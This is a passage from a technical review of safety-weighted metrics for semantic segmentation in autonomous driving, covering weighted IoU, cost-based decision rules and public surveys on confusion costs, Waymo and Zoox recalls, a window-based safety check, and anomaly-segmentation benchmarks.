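and a confusion within one category, such as a car labelled as a bus, gets the neutral 1/2. Breitenstein and colleagues do not present their matrix as generally valid, and they point to separate research on who should set such costs.

### Danger and difficulty in one average

Two of the five criteria, time to collision and confusion cost, relate to harm. Confidence and unusual location relate to how hard or odd a pixel is for the network, and crowdedness relates partly to each. Averaging all five can give a difficult but harmless pixel more weight than a dangerous one.

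In this invented example, the toddler from the first section is alone on the road, 50 metres ahead, and the network labels her as road with near certainty. In another part of the image, beyond 60 metres, the network labels a wall as a fence with a probability of only 0.4, in a place where fences are rare. Mistaking the child for road has the highest confusion cost on the scale.

| Criterion | Child labelled as road | Wall labelled as fence |
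|---|---|---|
| Crowdedness | 0.5 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0 | 1.2 |
| Unusual location | 0 | 1.8 |
| Time to collision | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confusion cost | 2 | 0.5 |
| Resulting weight $w$ | 1.13 | 1.40 |

A pixel of the child gets less weight than a pixel of the wall. The child's pixel gets barely more than the neutral weight because the network confidently predicts road, which is a normal class to predict at that location. With equal factors, the confusion cost can raise the weight by at most 0.6, no matter how much more a death costs in dollars than a dented bumper.

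The factors $\lambda_n$ could fix this particular case. If confusion cost had a factor of 6 and the other four criteria a factor of 1, the average factor would still be 2, but the child would get a weight of 2.57 and the wall 1.20. However, Breitenstein and colleagues give no method for choosing the factors, and they report only the combined score, so readers can't tell which criteria affected it. For one image, an unusual scene with many people close to the vehicle, no road straight ahead and a ship in the background, they show the four criteria with the most influence on the weights. Confusion cost, the only criterion that describes how badly someone could be hurt, had the least influence of the five and is not shown.

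The confidence criterion also makes networks hard to compare. Suppose two networks produce exactly the same labels, but one assigns 99% confidence to its errors and the other 50%. The overconfident network's errors get weights about 0.4 lower, so it gets the better score. Temperature scaling, which changes the probabilities but not the labels, would also change the score. This is a serious flaw when comparing networks, because a monitor based on uncertainty will miss overconfident errors. It matters less to a team that wants to know where its own network performs poorly.

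### What the experiments found

Breitenstein and colleagues trained one segmentation network, OCRNet, on the Cityscapes training images and tested it on the 500 validation images. They hand-picked three corner cases for each of six types from the validation images. They left out scenario-level cases because those need several frames. Cityscapes contains no hardware faults, so they simulated motion blur for the hardware type.

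The last column below is not in the paper. If $\bar{w}$ is the average weight of a class's wrong pixels, the formula can be rearranged to give

$$\bar{w} = \frac{1/\mathrm{IoU}_w - 1}{1/\mathrm{IoU} - 1}$$

The column applies this to the mean scores as if they belonged to one class, so the values are rough.

| Images | mIoU (%) | mIoU$_w$ (%) | Change (points) | Approximate average error weight |
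|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 80.23 | 80.35 | +0.12 | 0.99 |
| All corner cases | 74.12 | 72.33 | −1.79 | 1.10 |
| Domain | 54.06 | 48.98 | −5.08 | 1.23 |
| Collective | 78.01 | 75.71 | −2.30 | 1.14 |
| Contextual | 76.21 | 74.92 | −1.29 | 1.07 |
| Hardware | 79.48 | 78.98 | −0.50 | 1.03 |
| Object | 80.12 | 80.46 | +0.34 | 0.98 |
| Physical | 78.34 | 79.14 | +0.80 | 0.95 |

The weights barely change the score on the whole validation set. They lower it by 1.79 points on the corner cases, as Breitenstein and colleagues expected. The researchers conclude that domain and collective cases are the most relevant for their network, and that physical cases hardly affect it.

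The average weights stay close to 1, although the formula allows anything from 0 to 4, so the weighted score ranks the six types almost as plain mIoU does, with only hardware and physical cases swapping places. The ranking by size of the fall differs more, but part of each fall reflects how many errors there were to weight. If the errors in the domain images had had the same average weight as those in the collective images, the domain score would still have fallen by about 3.2 points, rather than the actual 5.08. The network already did badly on the domain images before weighting, with a plain mIoU of 54.06%.

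### Does a falling score mean that a type is relevant?

Three images per type are very few, because a rare class may then consist of one small object. With 19 classes, one class dropping from a good IoU to 0 lowers the mean by about 5 points, while the changes for hardware, object and physical cases are all below 1 point. Breitenstein and colleagues report no spread between images, so it is unclear whether three other images per type would have shown changes in the same direction.

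Their own examples give reason for doubt. In one object-level image, a crowded scene with a dog and a stroller, the score falls by 3.55 points, yet the score for object-level cases as a whole rises by 0.34. A team that relied on the result for the whole type would put object-level cases near the bottom of its list and might pass over this scene.

The object type is also difficult to judge with Cityscapes labels. Animals have no scored class, so under the usual scoring an error on the dog would not count, even with a weight, and only errors on the people and objects around it could lower the score. Domain cases are difficult to judge because the Cityscapes team avoided heavy rain and snow, so engineers can learn little from three of its images about the weather changes that worry them most.

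Scores that rise after weighting are also hard to interpret. In the physical-level example, overexposure washes out several cars. The image has an mIoU of 41.85%, almost 20 points below the average of 61.47% for single validation images, and weighting raises it to 43.04%. Breitenstein and colleagues see no effect of the overexposure on the labels and consider this case irrelevant for their network. They may be right, since a few badly labelled pixels of a rare class can cause a low score for a single image. But the rise shows only that the errors have low weights on average, and the network's confidence in a wrong label is one factor that lowers a weight.

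Breitenstein and colleagues also simulated a dangerous error by relabelling part of a person as road in a predicted image. The part still labelled as a person then starts higher in the image, which can make the person seem farther away. The altered image has an mIoU of 60.67% and a weighted mIoU of 56.03%. Because 60.67% is close to the average mIoU of 61.47%, they conclude that only the weighted score reveals the error.

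This comparison does not support the conclusion, because the paper does not report either score for the same image before the relabelling. The weighted score might already have been 56.5%. In the unaltered image with the ship, the weights lowered the score from 63.29% to 57.03%, a gap of 6.26 points, which is larger than the 4.64-point gap in the altered image. Measuring the effect of the relabelling would require scoring the image before and after it, which takes a few seconds of computing.

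A more basic problem is that the weight has little effect when the network completely misses the only person in an image. Suppose it labels all 1,500 of the toddler's pixels as road. The class person then has no true positives, so its IoU is 0 whatever the weight. Her pixels also count as false positives for road, but with 700,000 correct road pixels, even the maximum weight of 4 lowers the IoU of road only from 0.998 to 0.992. If ten classes appear in the image, the gap between mIoU and weighted mIoU grows by about 0.06 points. The miss itself lowers plain mIoU by around 9 points, because one class in ten goes from a good score to 0.

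Breitenstein and colleagues suggest finding corner cases in future by looking for large drops from mIoU to weighted mIoU. That search would rank an image with a half-found pedestrian above one where the only pedestrian is missed entirely. Searching for low weighted scores would avoid this mistake, but the unweighted part of the formula would then mostly determine which images are selected.

A missed child also barely changes the weighted score when many images are pooled. In the first section's example of 500 pooled images, the maximum weight would lower the IoU for person only from 0.99985 to 0.9994. Breitenstein and colleagues themselves consider the weighted score more useful for single images than for whole datasets.

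### What later work has made of it

So far, other researchers seem to have cited the weighted IoU more than they have used it. Schmidt and colleagues group it with other methods that measure corner cases by their effect on a performance score. They object that such methods rely on specific scenarios, such as pedestrians on the road, and do not explore enough how networks can generalise to unseen examples. The objection is only partly fair to the weighted IoU, because its weights come from pixels and not from a list of scenarios. However, a kind of scene missing from the test images still gets no score.

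Breitenstein and colleagues hope the metric will help teams select training data, but it also requires ground truth, so it can only rank images that someone has already labelled. For unlabelled recordings, a team could at best use the results for whole types of corner case, for instance by looking for more crowds, and those results are based on three images per type.

*Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels once it is set up. It shares three of the earlier paper's eight authors but cites that paper only in passing. The method runs a network that outlines individual objects many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. From this variation it predicts whether an object is a corner case, meaning that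 its class is wrong or its outline fits poorly. A poor fit means a plain IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, with no weight for danger. The method also cannot flag an object that the network missed in every run, because there is no prediction whose uncertainty it could measure. The confidence criterion in the weighted IoU has a milder form of this weakness. The ground truth reveals the missed person, but the error still gets less weight if the network was confident.

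A fall of 5 points also has no clear meaning on the road. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes safety-weighted scores for object detectors because they do not give an interpretable physical quantity for a single error. The same objection applies to the weighted IoU. A weight of 1.13 has no unit and depends on how somebody rescaled five criteria, so it cannot be compared with what a vehicle can do, as a braking distance or an impact speed can.

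*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of detection methods, finds no comprehensive way to assess the relevance of edge cases. It recommends rating exposure, severity and criticality separately, where criticality includes the time left to react and whether the vehicle can recover. By this standard, moderate fog is a lower risk for a vehicle that combines its sensors well, even if the camera network alone performs badly in it. The weighted IoU has no term for exposure or for other sensors, so a large fall on domain cases does not show that the vehicle is in danger. The survey also recommends checking detected cases against the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for instance in a simulation where the vehicle reacts to its own errors. Breitenstein and colleagues did not run such a test. A simple version would feed the erroneous labels to a planner and check whether larger falls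 in the weighted IoU go with more collisions.

A simpler score, Safe-mIoU, has had more practical use. *IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark of Indian traffic in bad weather, introduced it a month after the weighted IoU appeared. The score arranges the classes in a tree. When a confusion involves an important class, such as pedestrians, vehicles or traffic signs, the penalty grows with the distance between the two classes in the tree. The *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (2024) then adopted the score. Safe-mIoU ignores how far objects are from the car, so it penalises a missed pedestrian at 5 metres no more per pixel than one at 100. But the only data it needs are the labels, not depth maps or confidence values, and it applies the same penalties to every network. Someone must still decide which confusions are worse than others.

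## Which confusions between classes are worst, and who decides?

Safe-mIoU and the weighted IoU penalise bad confusions after the network has labelled the image. Engineers can also apply such penalties earlier, when the software turns each pixel's probabilities into a label. A penalty at that step can change the label itself, so a patch that would have been "road" may become "person".

### From probabilities to the cheapest label

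Engineers write down a number $c(k,y)$ for every possible confusion: the cost of labelling a pixel $k$ when its true class is $y$. A correct label costs 0. Together these numbers form the confusion cost matrix. As in the loss-based definition of corner cases, the network's probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ then give every possible label an expected cost. A cost-based decision rule picks the label with the lowest one:

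$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{k} \sum_{y} c(k,y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a dog on a street. The network gives part of the image a probability of 60% for street and 40% for dog. Suppose that overlooking a dog is twice as bad as reporting one that is not there, so the losses are 2 and 1. The label "street" then has an expected loss of $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, and "dog" has $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. The rule therefore chooses "dog", although "street" is more probable.

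With only two classes, the costs amount to a threshold. The rule labels a pixel "person" instead of "road" when

$$p(\text{person} \mid x) > \frac{c(\text{person},\text{road})}{c(\text{person},\text{road}) + c(\text{road},\text{person})}$$

In the dog example, the threshold is 1/3. If overlooking a person is rated 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%. Only the ratios between the matrix entries matter, so multiplying the whole matrix by ten doesn't change any label.

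If every confusion has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty for label $k$ is $1 - p(k \mid x)$, which is lowest for the most probable label. The usual rule of choosing the most probable label therefore also implies a penalty matrix, one in which all confusions are equally bad. This rule minimises the expected number of wrong pixels, but it counts a pedestrian labelled as road the same as a tree labelled as a building.

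### No decision rule is neutral

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, conclude that every decision rule contains a value judgement. A segmentation network outputs only probabilities, so some rule has to turn them into labels. Different rules miss different things, and in the long run some of these misses will lead to deaths. Anyone who picks a rule, or leaves the default in place, therefore weighs human lives against other considerations.

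Passing the class probabilities to the planner doesn't avoid the decision about which confusions are worst, because someone must still make the same judgement when setting how probable a person must be before the vehicle brakes. However, the decision often makes little difference, because when the network is nearly certain of a label, only extreme penalties for particular confusions would change it.

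To see how much the choice of costs affects the result, Chan and colleagues applied three cost matrices to the output of one trained network on the Cityscapes validation images. They grouped the classes into six categories: drivable ground, non-drivable ground, static objects, signs and signals, humans, and vehicles. Their "robotistic" matrix gives every confusion the same cost. The "altruistic" matrix sets a cost of 1,000 for labelling a human as drivable ground and 10 for labelling a static object as drivable ground. The "egoistic" matrix, meant to protect only the passenger, swaps these two costs.

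The table gives results for the part of the image where road is the most common class. Precision is the share of pixels labelled as a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's pixels that the network labels correctly.

| Costs | Person precision (%) | Person recall (%) | Building precision (%) | Building recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.12 | 99.81 | 22.56 | 93.65 |
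| Robotistic | 89.87 | 94.98 | 80.99 | 94.94 |
| Egoistic | 93.88 | 70.07 | 15.15 | 99.93 |

With altruistic costs, the network misses almost no person pixels, but nearly six in ten of the pixels it labels as person are something else. With egoistic costs, it misses 30% of the person pixels, and about 85% of the pixels it labels as building in the road area are wrong. A planner that relied on those labels would place buildings all over the road, so the egoistic matrix seems a poor choice even for a passenger who cares only about themselves. Chan and colleagues set both matrices ad hoc and do not claim that they accurately represent real attitudes. The experiment shows that costs can change the labels a great deal, but it cannot settle which costs are right.

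Moral theories do not settle which confusions are worst either. Chan and colleagues mention a German ethics commission's demand that protecting individuals take precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. A strict reading could forbid ever mistaking a human for anything else. But softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so an infinite penalty for missing a human would cause every pixel to be labeled "human", and the car could not move. Any usable matrix therefore has to allow some risk of missing people.

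### Letting class frequencies set the costs

One way to avoid picking numbers by hand is to derive them from the training data. The maximum likelihood rule divides each probability by the class's share of the training pixels, $p(k)$, and picks the largest result:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k} \frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(k)}$$

This is the same as setting the penalty for missing class $y$ to $1/p(y)$, so rarer classes carry a higher penalty.

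*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) tests the rule on a Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 images that includes motorways and country roads. Drivable pixels outnumber person pixels by about 115 to 1. With these overall frequencies, the rule would choose person over road once the probability of person exceeded about 0.9%. The team instead computed separate frequencies for each pixel position, since people rarely appear near the top of an image.

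On 200 test images, switching from the usual rule to the maximum likelihood rule reduced the share of people whom the network missed entirely from 36% to 17%. Average recall for person regions rose from 48.1% to 73.1%, while precision fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. The images contained 368 separate person regions; the usual rule produced 289, and the maximum likelihood rule produced 857. The mean IoU over all classes fell from 68.8% to 63.6%.

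However, a class's rarity is a poor guide to its importance. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *MetaFusion* that walls, fences and poles take up about as few pixels in Cityscapes as pedestrians do. The rule could therefore give a fence priority over a person. They avoided this by merging the classes into eight categories, among which humans are clearly underrepresented. This is sensible, but people chose the grouping to get the priority they wanted, so the rule still depends on a value judgement. Frequencies also depend on where a team films. If it records more images in crowded city centres, person pixels become more common, and the rule penalises missing a pedestrian less.

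### Asking the public

Other researchers rate confusions by estimated harm. Breitenstein and colleagues used injury grades, and *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) bases the cost of misreading a traffic sign on potential fines and vehicle damage. For *What Should AI See?*, Chan and colleagues surveyed the public online. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers. Each question showed a Cityscapes image with one object highlighted, and participants rated how bad it would be to mistake that object for each of the other five categories, on a seven-step scale from 1 (as bad as confusing a car with a bus) to 1,000,000 (fatal). Each participant answered either as a passenger of the self-driving car or as a road user outside it, assigned at random.

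Respondents who answered as outside road users assigned an average cost of $10^{5.51}$, or about 324,000, to labelling a human as drivable ground. Those who answered as passengers assigned $10^{4.74}$, or about 55,000. Women and men differed even more, with women assigning about 447,000 and men about 40,000.

Chan and colleagues tested the differences by shuffling the group labels a million times. When they compared passengers with outsiders, 0.52% of the shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one. When they compared women with men, none did. But each participant gave about ten answers, and the team seems to have shuffled the labels of individual answers rather than of participants. Answers from one person are probably similar, so the test may overstate how certain the differences are.

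The team then applied each group's average costs to a segmentation network and counted the people it overlooked in the Cityscapes validation images. A person was overlooked if the network labelled at most half of their pixels as human. The two distances are the paper's assumed braking distances, 20.6 metres at 30 km/h and 46.5 metres at 50 km/h.

| Source of the costs | Cost of human labelled as drivable ground | Human recall (%) | Human precision (%) | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Overlooked within 46.5 m |
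|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | $10^{4.74}$ | 94.6 | 85.0 | 77 | 534 |
| Outside road users | $10^{5.51}$ | 93.7 | 86.2 | 82 | 607 |
| Men | $10^{4.60}$ | 94.2 | 85.6 | 79 | 550 |
| Women | $10^{5.65}$ | 94.0 | 86.0 | 81 | 599 |
| Equal costs | 1 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 90 | 745 |

There were 817 people within the shorter distance. The paper gives a total of 2,394 for the longer distance, but its percentages fit only 3,942, so somebody probably swapped the digits.

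The network overlooked fewer people with any of the four groups' costs than with equal costs. The passengers' costs reduced the number most, by 28% (211 people) within 46.5 metres but only 14% (13 people) within 20.6 metres, where a miss leaves the least time to brake. Even with the passengers' costs, the network overlooked about one in eleven people within 20.6 metres.

With costs averaged over all participants, recall for humans rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, precision fell from 88.2% to 85.5%, and mean IoU fell from 90.0% to 81.6%. The IoU for humans fell by only 1.4 points, so most of the drop in mean IoU came from other categories. A team that judged the change by mean IoU alone would reject it, even though the network finds more people.

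The outside road users and the women considered it worst to overlook a person, but the costs they chose made the network overlook more people. They also gave higher costs to the opposite mistake, labeling something else as a person, and the network's decision depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If one group sets the cost of a missed person at 50,000 and of a false one at 5,000, the network labels a pixel "person" when the probability is above 9%. If a second group chooses 300,000 and 60,000, both costs are higher, but the threshold rises to 17%, so the network misses more people. Chan and colleagues think that participants who gave high costs throughout probably did not foresee this effect.

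### Needless braking

A network that labels more pixels as human will also raise more false alarms. In *The Ethical Dilemma*, Chan and colleagues consider unjustified emergency braking much less harmful than overlooking a person on the street. That is surely right in a typical case, but needless braking can hurt people too. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, analysed hard braking by Zoox robotaxis and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries.

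Zoox recalled the software of 258 vehicles in March 2025. According to NHTSA, the vehicles could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. Zoox said the software may have reacted too cautiously or wrongly anticipated a collision. Both can happen even when every pixel is classified correctly, but mistaking something else for a pedestrian could cause the same kind of braking.

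One response is to filter out the false alarms. In the *MetaFusion* experiments on Cityscapes, the maximum likelihood rule reduced the number of overlooked human regions from 839 to 476 but raised the number of false ones from 865 to 4,885, or about 11 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. Chan and colleagues then trained a second model to discard the doubtful regions that only the maximum likelihood rule had labelled as human. It uses the network's uncertainty and the region's surroundings, and the most useful input was whether a bicycle was next to the region.

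After filtering, 553 misses and 1,606 false alarms remained, or 2.6 extra false alarms per miss avoided. The filter discarded 77 of the regions that the rule had recovered, and the network still raised nearly twice as many false alarms as with equal costs. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often a false region makes the car brake, which cannot be measured from single images.

### Untrained raters and missing distances

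The survey asked untrained people to set technical parameters. The 412 participants who rated its difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated), and some complained that it was too hard for non-experts. Participants who were supposed to think as pedestrians saw the same pictures as everyone else, all taken from the car. All participants were volunteers and may have been unusually interested in the subject.

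Chan and colleagues accept these limits and neither recommend nor advise against using the survey's matrices in a vehicle. They suggest showing participants a bird's-eye view of the people their chosen values would cause the network to overlook, and repeating the exercise in a driving simulator. This would address the most serious problem, which is that participants chose values without seeing the effects.

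The stronger argument for surveys is that the public has to live with the result. The fall in overlooked people is a weak argument, since an engineer could achieve it without a survey by raising the penalty for missing a human. Chan and colleagues cite a European expert group that wants the wider public involved in designing automated vehicles. They also cite the German commission's rule, which forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows general programming that reduces injuries. A matrix fixed in advance can satisfy that rule if it treats all humans alike and lowers the number of people hurt.

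The paper also contains a commentary from the car industry's perspective, and two of its authors worked for the Volkswagen group. The commentary describes the survey approach as a possible candidate for designing automated driving systems, because the network detected more pedestrians at almost the same rate of false positives. This slightly understates the increase in false positives, since the share of wrong pixels among those labelled human rose from 11.8% to 14.5%. The commentary also recommends clearer survey tasks and suggests comparing the network with what people see in a scene. Its main reservation is that safety is a property of the whole vehicle. A planner may compensate for some perception errors, so engineers need to test the costs in the complete system.

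Like Safe-mIoU, a confusion cost matrix ignores how far away a person is. Survey participants saw people at particular distances, but averaging their answers removed this information. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2020) lets the costs differ from pixel to pixel. In principle, an engineer could use this to assign a higher cost to misses near the bottom of the image, which are usually near the car. The paper varies the costs only to account for how often each class appears at each position, so they still do not depend on danger.

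### The pole that Waymo's software undervalued

Similar costs also matter in vehicles on the road. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The car was damaged, but nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter acknowledging the resulting recall, lists up to 672 affected vehicles and describes the fault as a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object.

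Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision, all of which had to hold:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

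A damage score applies to an object and a confusion cost to a pair of classes, but a value that is too low has much the same effect in both cases, because it gives too little weight to a dangerous mistake. The report does not define the score, and it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Somebody may have set the value for poles too low, or the software may have mistaken this pole for something softer. In either case the score was wrong for a solid wooden pole. Going by Waymo's description, a higher score or a hard edge on the map would have prevented this kind of collision. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all affected vehicles had the updates by 6 June.

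A utility pole is a very ordinary object, so a search for unfamiliar objects would probably have passed over this scene.

Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 such collisions, none with injuries, and attributes them to how the software detected the objects or how it responded to them. The report does not specify which, so it is unclear whether a low damage score contributed to these collisions as well.

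## Does it matter where in the image an error or unknown object lies?

The result of the safety check that Cheng and colleagues propose depends on where the wrong pixels are and how closely they cluster. Unlike a confusion cost matrix, the check treats all class confusions alike.

### Clusters of wrong pixels

The check compares a prediction with the ground truth, marks every pixel as right or wrong, and then applies three steps:

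1. It ignores errors outside a critical region. In the team's experiment, this region was at the bottom centre of the image and took up 70% of the height and 60% of the width.
2. It forgives errors along the borders of objects. If a pixel lies on a border in the ground truth and the network gave it the class of a neighbouring pixel, the error no longer counts. Annotators cannot place such borders exactly, and a planner's safety buffer should absorb small shifts.
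3. It slides a square window over the remaining errors. If wrong pixels fill at least half of any window measuring 20 by 20 pixels or more, the verdict is "unsafe".

At 50 metres, where each pixel covers 0.93 cm as in the first section's example, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers a square with sides of about 18.5 cm. At 25 metres, the sides are about 9 cm. Cheng and colleagues take 50 metres as the longest distance at which an error could affect safety, so the window size is cautious for everything closer. However, they do not report the resolution at which their network processed the images. If the software had halved the resolution, the sides would be 37 cm at 50 metres.

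A rim of wrong pixels along a straight border fills half of a 20-pixel window only if it is ten pixels thick. Ten pixels is about 9 cm at 50 metres, which a reasonable buffer can absorb. But the network could miss all of a signpost eight pixels wide and still pass, because the signpost never fills more than 40% of a window. Cheng and colleagues mention that engineers could use other window shapes for thin objects.

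Testing only the smallest window can miss spread-out errors, because their density can stay below the threshold in every small window but exceed it in a larger one. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and only the four corners of a 3 by 3 square are wrong. Every 2 by 2 window inside the square contains one error, a density of 1/4, and passes, but the whole square has a density of 4/9 and fails.

Testing every size up to the width of the image would be slow, so the team uses a bound that shrinks as the search goes on. Let $C$ be the largest number of errors in any window of the current size, starting with the whole image. A window with sides of $k$ pixels can reach the density threshold $\alpha$ only if

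$$k \le \sqrt{C/\alpha}$$

With 10,000 wrong pixels and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 141.4. A window 142 or more pixels wide cannot be half full of errors, even if they are all in one clump, so the software starts at 141. Suppose the fullest window of that size contains 1,000 errors. No smaller window can contain more, because each one fits inside a window 141 pixels wide. The bound falls to 44.7, so the software skips from 141 to 44. It repeats this until a window reaches the threshold, which means "unsafe", or the size drops below 20, which means "safe".

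Cheng and colleagues show results for two Cityscapes images. The network labelled about 86% of the pixels correctly in one, which the check classed as unsafe, and about 84% in the other, which it classed as safe. An image with higher pixel accuracy can therefore get the worse safety result, which follows almost directly from the check's design. Two selected images cannot show how often the check and pixel accuracy rank images differently across a dataset. The team also did not feed the labels to a planner to see whether the "unsafe" image leads to a worse path. The check gives the same weight to a bus labelled as a truck as to a child labelled as road, although the team invites others to add class weights.

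### Objects of no known class

The check needs a correct class for every pixel, so it cannot measure errors on a deer or a lost mattress, for which Cityscapes has no scored class. Anomaly segmentation is the task of finding such objects, the semantic corner cases of the second section. A detector gives every pixel a score for how unlikely it is to belong to any known class. The simplest score, like the confidence criterion in the weighted IoU, is 1 minus the network's largest class probability, so it misses unknown objects that the network labels with high confidence. Many newer detectors therefore also train on street scenes with objects pasted in from other datasets, or compare each part of the image with what the training images contain.

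Researchers mostly use two measures to grade these scores. Average precision summarises all possible thresholds. As the threshold falls, the detector marks more pixels, so its recall $R$ for anomalous pixels rises while its precision $P$ usually falls. Average precision weights the precision at each threshold $n$ by the gain in recall:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that the detector marks as anomalous when its threshold is set so that it marks 95% of the anomalous pixels.

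A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms, because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports absolute numbers for a detector that scores lidar points instead of pixels. Only 87,499 of the 194 million points in its 1,960 test scans belong to anomalies. Adding camera images lowered FPR95 from 34.85% to 10.61%, and false alarms from 67.54 million points to 20.55 million. That still leaves about 10,500 false alarms per scan, compared with roughly 42 correctly detected anomalous points.

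### Anywhere in the image, or only on the road?

Benchmarks for anomaly segmentation differ in which objects they contain and which pixels they score. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) introduced a benchmark with two parts. The Static part pastes objects onto Cityscapes images. The other part adds labels to photographs from Lost & Found, a dataset of small road obstacles, so that false alarms beside the road also count. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), scored normal pixels make up 81% of the image in this second part's validation set, compared with 15% in the original Lost & Found test set, which labels only the road and the obstacles.

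The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has two tracks. The Anomaly track contains 100 photographs from the web, in which animals, unusual vehicles and other objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes can appear anywhere in the image. The Obstacle track has 327 images, in which any object surrounded by drivable road counts as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Everything off the road is void in this track, so missed objects and false alarms there don't affect the score.

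The last column below gives the average precision of a detector that guesses at random, which equals the share of anomalous pixels among the pixels evaluated. These values are not in the papers.

| Benchmark | Objects to find | Pixels that count | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | Unknown objects on the road | Most of the image | 0.3 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Anomaly | Unknown objects anywhere | Most of the image | 14.4 |
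| SegmentMeIfYouCan, Obstacle | Any object on the road | Road only | 0.3 |

An average precision of 90% is therefore a much larger improvement over chance on the Obstacle track than on the Anomaly track.

A fallen tree would count as normal on the Anomaly track and as an obstacle on the Obstacle track. Huang and colleagues prefer to call it an obstacle rather than an anomaly, because it belongs to the familiar class vegetation and only its location is abnormal. A deer on the verge would be an anomaly on the Anomaly track and void on the Obstacle track. A child on the road also meets the Obstacle track's definition of an obstacle. But Chan and colleagues chose only objects that also count as unknown, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so the track does not test whether a detector finds children.

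Obstacles on the road seem to be easier to find than anomalies in general. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) tested their detector under both rules on ISSU, a large dataset with unknown objects. After training on Cityscapes, it had an FPR95 of 4.8% for road obstacles and 20.4% for anomalies on one part of the dataset, and 1.7% and 16.9% on the other. Training on ISSU's own images almost doubled the average precision for anomalies but raised it by only about two points for obstacles. Laskar (2025) likewise notes in the dataset's supplement that changing datasets between training and testing affects the obstacle task less. A likely reason is that roads look more alike from place to place than the scenery around them.

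The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On ISSU's still images with anomalies anywhere in the image, UNO, an older method, had a higher average precision than SAFe (55.5% against 32.1%) but a much worse FPR95 (92.9% against 16.9%). At strict thresholds, the pixels UNO marked were more often anomalous, but it scored some anomalous pixels so low that finding 95% of all anomalous pixels would mean marking nearly the whole image. Laskar attributes high FPR95 values on ISSU mainly to anomalies that the detectors missed. FPR95 is the more informative measure for a vehicle that must not overlook an obstacle.

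### Building the road into the detector

Several recent methods use the location of the road in the detector itself. The most direct one comes from Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, who call it SOTA. They object that earlier detectors raise false alarms on roadside vegetation and distant buildings, which have nothing to do with navigation. Their software takes the anomaly score $a_i$ from an existing detector and multiplies it by a road mask $r_i$, which is 1 where a segmentation network sees road and 0 elsewhere:

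$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i\, r_i$$

The network usually does not classify an unknown object on the road as road, so the object leaves a hole in the mask, and the multiplication then sets its score to 0. Zheng and colleagues try to fill such holes with erosion, which shrinks the road region, followed by dilation, which expands it again. In that order, the operations can remove road pixels but never add any. Filling small holes requires the reverse order, so either the formula contains a mistake or the step does not do what they intended. The effect is limited because a later stage combines the filtered scores with the unfiltered ones, partly to catch objects that extend beyond the road.

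The full system raised average precision from 85.42% to 92.46% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images, and from 70.81% to 76.10% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Most of the improvement came from using and fine-tuning a large pretrained segmentation model that outlines whole objects, and little came from road information. Adding the road-filtered scores to an otherwise identical version raised average precision by 0.10 points on the first dataset and 1.89 on the second, and lowered FPR95 by 0.39 and 0.68 points. When the system used the plain road mask instead of the filtered scores, average precision on both datasets was lower than with no road information.

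Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, instead treat holes in the road region as possible obstacles. Their software draws an outline around the road region, fills it in, and passes an image of each gap inside the outline to CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. If CLIP matches the image to one of the 19 known classes with a confidence above 0.8, the software drops the candidate. Otherwise it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99. Pixels elsewhere keep the score from an existing detector, so the software does not discard a deer detected beside the road.

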